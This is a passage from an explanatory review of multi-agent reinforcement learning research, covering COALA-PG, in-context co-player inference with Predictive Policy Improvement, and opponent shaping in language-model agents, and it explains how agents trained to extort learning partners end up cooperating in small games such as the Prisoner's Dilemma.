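Meulemans and colleagues then tried CleanUp-lite, a game on a 5 × 4 grid. Players earn rewards by picking apples, but no apples grow while three or more squares of the river are dirty. Cleaning takes time and benefits both players equally, so each would prefer the other to do it. Players can also freeze each other for five time steps. When playing each other, COALA-PG agents earned more than agents trained by the other model-free rules did. They also froze each other less often and shared the cleaning more fairly. When paired with naive learners, they got their partners to do more of the cleaning.

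None of this training used partner data, but it took a lot of simulation. One Prisoner's Dilemma trial takes 320 games, and each agent trained on 128 trials per update for 3,000 updates, or about 123 million games in total. The CleanUp-lite settings imply about 315 billion time steps per agent, nearly ten times what Fictitious Co-Play used in Overcooked. Even with this much simulation, naive learners starting from scratch would have learned too slowly to be useful partners, so in the mixed group they began each trial as copies of the learning-aware agents.

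### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Training agents to exploit learners can lead them to cooperate with each other, odd as that seems. Meulemans and colleagues investigated this in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma simple enough to calculate rewards exactly. They first trained agents with naive learners, which the agents learned to extort. They then trained two of these extorters together, and the pair moved to full cooperation.

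The 0.8 strategy shows why. If two players both use it, each act of cooperation has an 80% chance of being returned, so cooperation soon dies out and both end up with nothing. But each now has a partner who rewards cooperation. Cooperating once more lowers Alice's payoff by 1 and raises her expected payoff in the next round by 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. She therefore gains by becoming more cooperative, and so does Bob.

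Cooperation required both naive and learning-aware partners. Across 32 random seeds, groups that mixed the two reached cooperation, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Without naive learners, no agent sees a partner change in response to its behaviour, so none learns that rewarding cooperation produces more of it. The naive learners move the group away from defection, and the presence of other extorters then moves it away from extortion.

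This also explains why two LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated only a few of each other's learning steps, but tried to extort each other and scored badly when they looked 20 steps ahead. Alice's simulation of Bob starts from his real strategy. After a few simulated steps he still resembles the extorter she is facing, but after 20 he has become a compliant learner, unlike the real Bob. Simulating more steps therefore predicts a naive learner more accurately but prepares Alice less well for a partner who isn't naive.

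### Learning within a single game

These methods still divide agents into those that learn quickly and those that observe that learning. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes this division by using networks that learn in context during a game. Earlier tests of in-context adaptation used fixed partners and shared rewards, whereas in this paper half of the partners are also learning and each player is trained to maximize its own payoff.

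Each game is a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. A learning agent plays half of its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consists of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening round and one for each outcome of the previous round. The agent has to work out which kind of partner it has from the history of the game.

Weis and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, both with a small recurrent network. One used advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes no allowance for a partner who learns. The other used a new method, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), inspired by the MUPI framework in which Alice also predicts her own actions:

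1. Train the network to predict the next action, observation and reward in recorded games.
2. At each decision, use the network to simulate the next 15 rounds after each possible action, and estimate the total reward Q.
3. Multiply the network's predicted probability for each action by exp(βQ), rescale, and choose an action with the resulting probabilities.
4. Add the new games to the recordings and train the network again from scratch.

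With β = 0.01, an action worth 10 more points than the alternative gains only about 10% in relative probability. These shifts add up because the network learns to predict its own improved play. PPI started with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies, then ran for 30 phases of 20,000 games each, for a total of 800,000 games, or 80 million rounds. It also simulates 15 rounds before every move, so each decision takes more computation than A2C's single pass through the network.

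Over ten random seeds, both kinds of agent converged to cooperation with other learners. Two changes to the training removed the effect, and the agents ended in mutual defection:

- **Partner labels.** At the start of each game, the researchers told the agent its partner's exact probabilities if the partner was fixed, or that it was a learner.
- **No fixed strategies.** The agent played only with another learner. PPI's initial recordings then contained random actions instead of games between fixed strategies.

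In the first case the agent doesn't need to infer anything, and in the second it can't learn to infer because its partners don't vary.

### From adaptation to extortion

Weis and colleagues argue that fast adaptation within a game takes the place of the naive learner. To test this, they separated the process into three steps.

The first agent trained only with random fixed strategies and learned to identify its partner during the game and settle on a best response. A new agent then trained with the first, whose weights were frozen, and learned to extort it by exploiting how it adapted to whatever treatment it received. Finally, two extorters trained together. Within each game, each drew more cooperation out of the other, and the updates to their weights reinforced the change until the PPI agents cooperated.

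The A2C agents were less reliable. In the last step they moved towards cooperation at first, but some runs later collapsed into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The A2C extorter averaged about 1.25 points per round, more than the 1 point it would have earned from mutual cooperation, while the PPI extorter averaged only about 0.9. The A2C extorter's play was irregular, and Weis and colleagues suggest it had found a complicated weakness in that particular frozen network.

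The three steps show that the mechanism can work, at least for PPI, but they don't prove that it is the only cause of cooperation in the mixed pool. Some random fixed strategies reciprocate strongly enough to make cooperating worthwhile, so an agent that can't tell a learner from a reciprocator may cooperate with both. Labels would remove both this confusion and the need for inference, so the first ablation fits either explanation. However, the mixed pool also provides direct evidence for extortion. Partway through training, agents tried to extort each other early in each game, and cooperation rose afterwards.

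The method combines two assumptions about Bob that earlier approaches used separately. The random strategies are a population of simulated partners, as in Overcooked, and by playing with them Alice learns to infer her partner's strategy from his history. Her network acts like a Bayesian learner whose prior is the training pool, but without an explicit list of types. The other learners are partners whose behaviour in later games depends on how Alice treats them now, which is not true of frozen populations.

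Adapting well is therefore also risky. The agent from the first step is an excellent partner for anyone with a fixed strategy, but it earns less than its share with someone who has learned how it adapts. Cooperation emerges only when both sides can apply that pressure. If Alice and Bob share all rewards, Alice gains nothing by extorting Bob, because she loses whatever he loses. Influencing his learning then means leading him to a better convention.

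### Small games and familiar learners

Weis and colleagues tested only the Prisoner's Dilemma, with fixed partners that remember a single round. The length of the game, 100 rounds, may also matter. In the last round, neither player's choice can affect later play, so each does better by defecting. Once both expect that, the same reasoning applies to round 99, and so on back to the start. Weis and colleagues consider 100 rounds long enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a network that could count the rounds might not.

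The choice of pool is another assumption about Bob. The second ablation compares a half-and-half mixture with a pool that has no fixed strategies, so it doesn't show how much variety is enough. Weis and colleagues prove that PPI has equilibria in which each agent's network predicts, as well as it can, the games that its own predictions help produce, but the proof doesn't require those games to be cooperative.

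The results also provide little evidence about a Bob who learns by an unfamiliar method, because PPI agents trained with PPI agents and A2C agents with A2C agents. The evidence for the older methods is slightly broader. LOLA was tested in a tournament, and Meulemans and colleagues report that COALA-PG agents steered M-FOS agents into cooperating. But those tests involve only a handful of algorithms in small games, and they don't compare Alice's score with the best possible score with each learner.

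Weis and colleagues hope that language models will develop in the same way, since they already adapt in context and train on varied behaviour. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) offers some evidence that such models can influence each other's learning. Its method, ShapeLLM, trained language-model agents to exploit other learning agents in three repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In two others, a coordination game and a modified Prisoner's Dilemma, it guided the players to outcomes that benefited both. The models influenced each other only through play, without access to each other's parameters. But these are also small matrix games, and training one model to shape another requires the designer to choose in advance which will lead.
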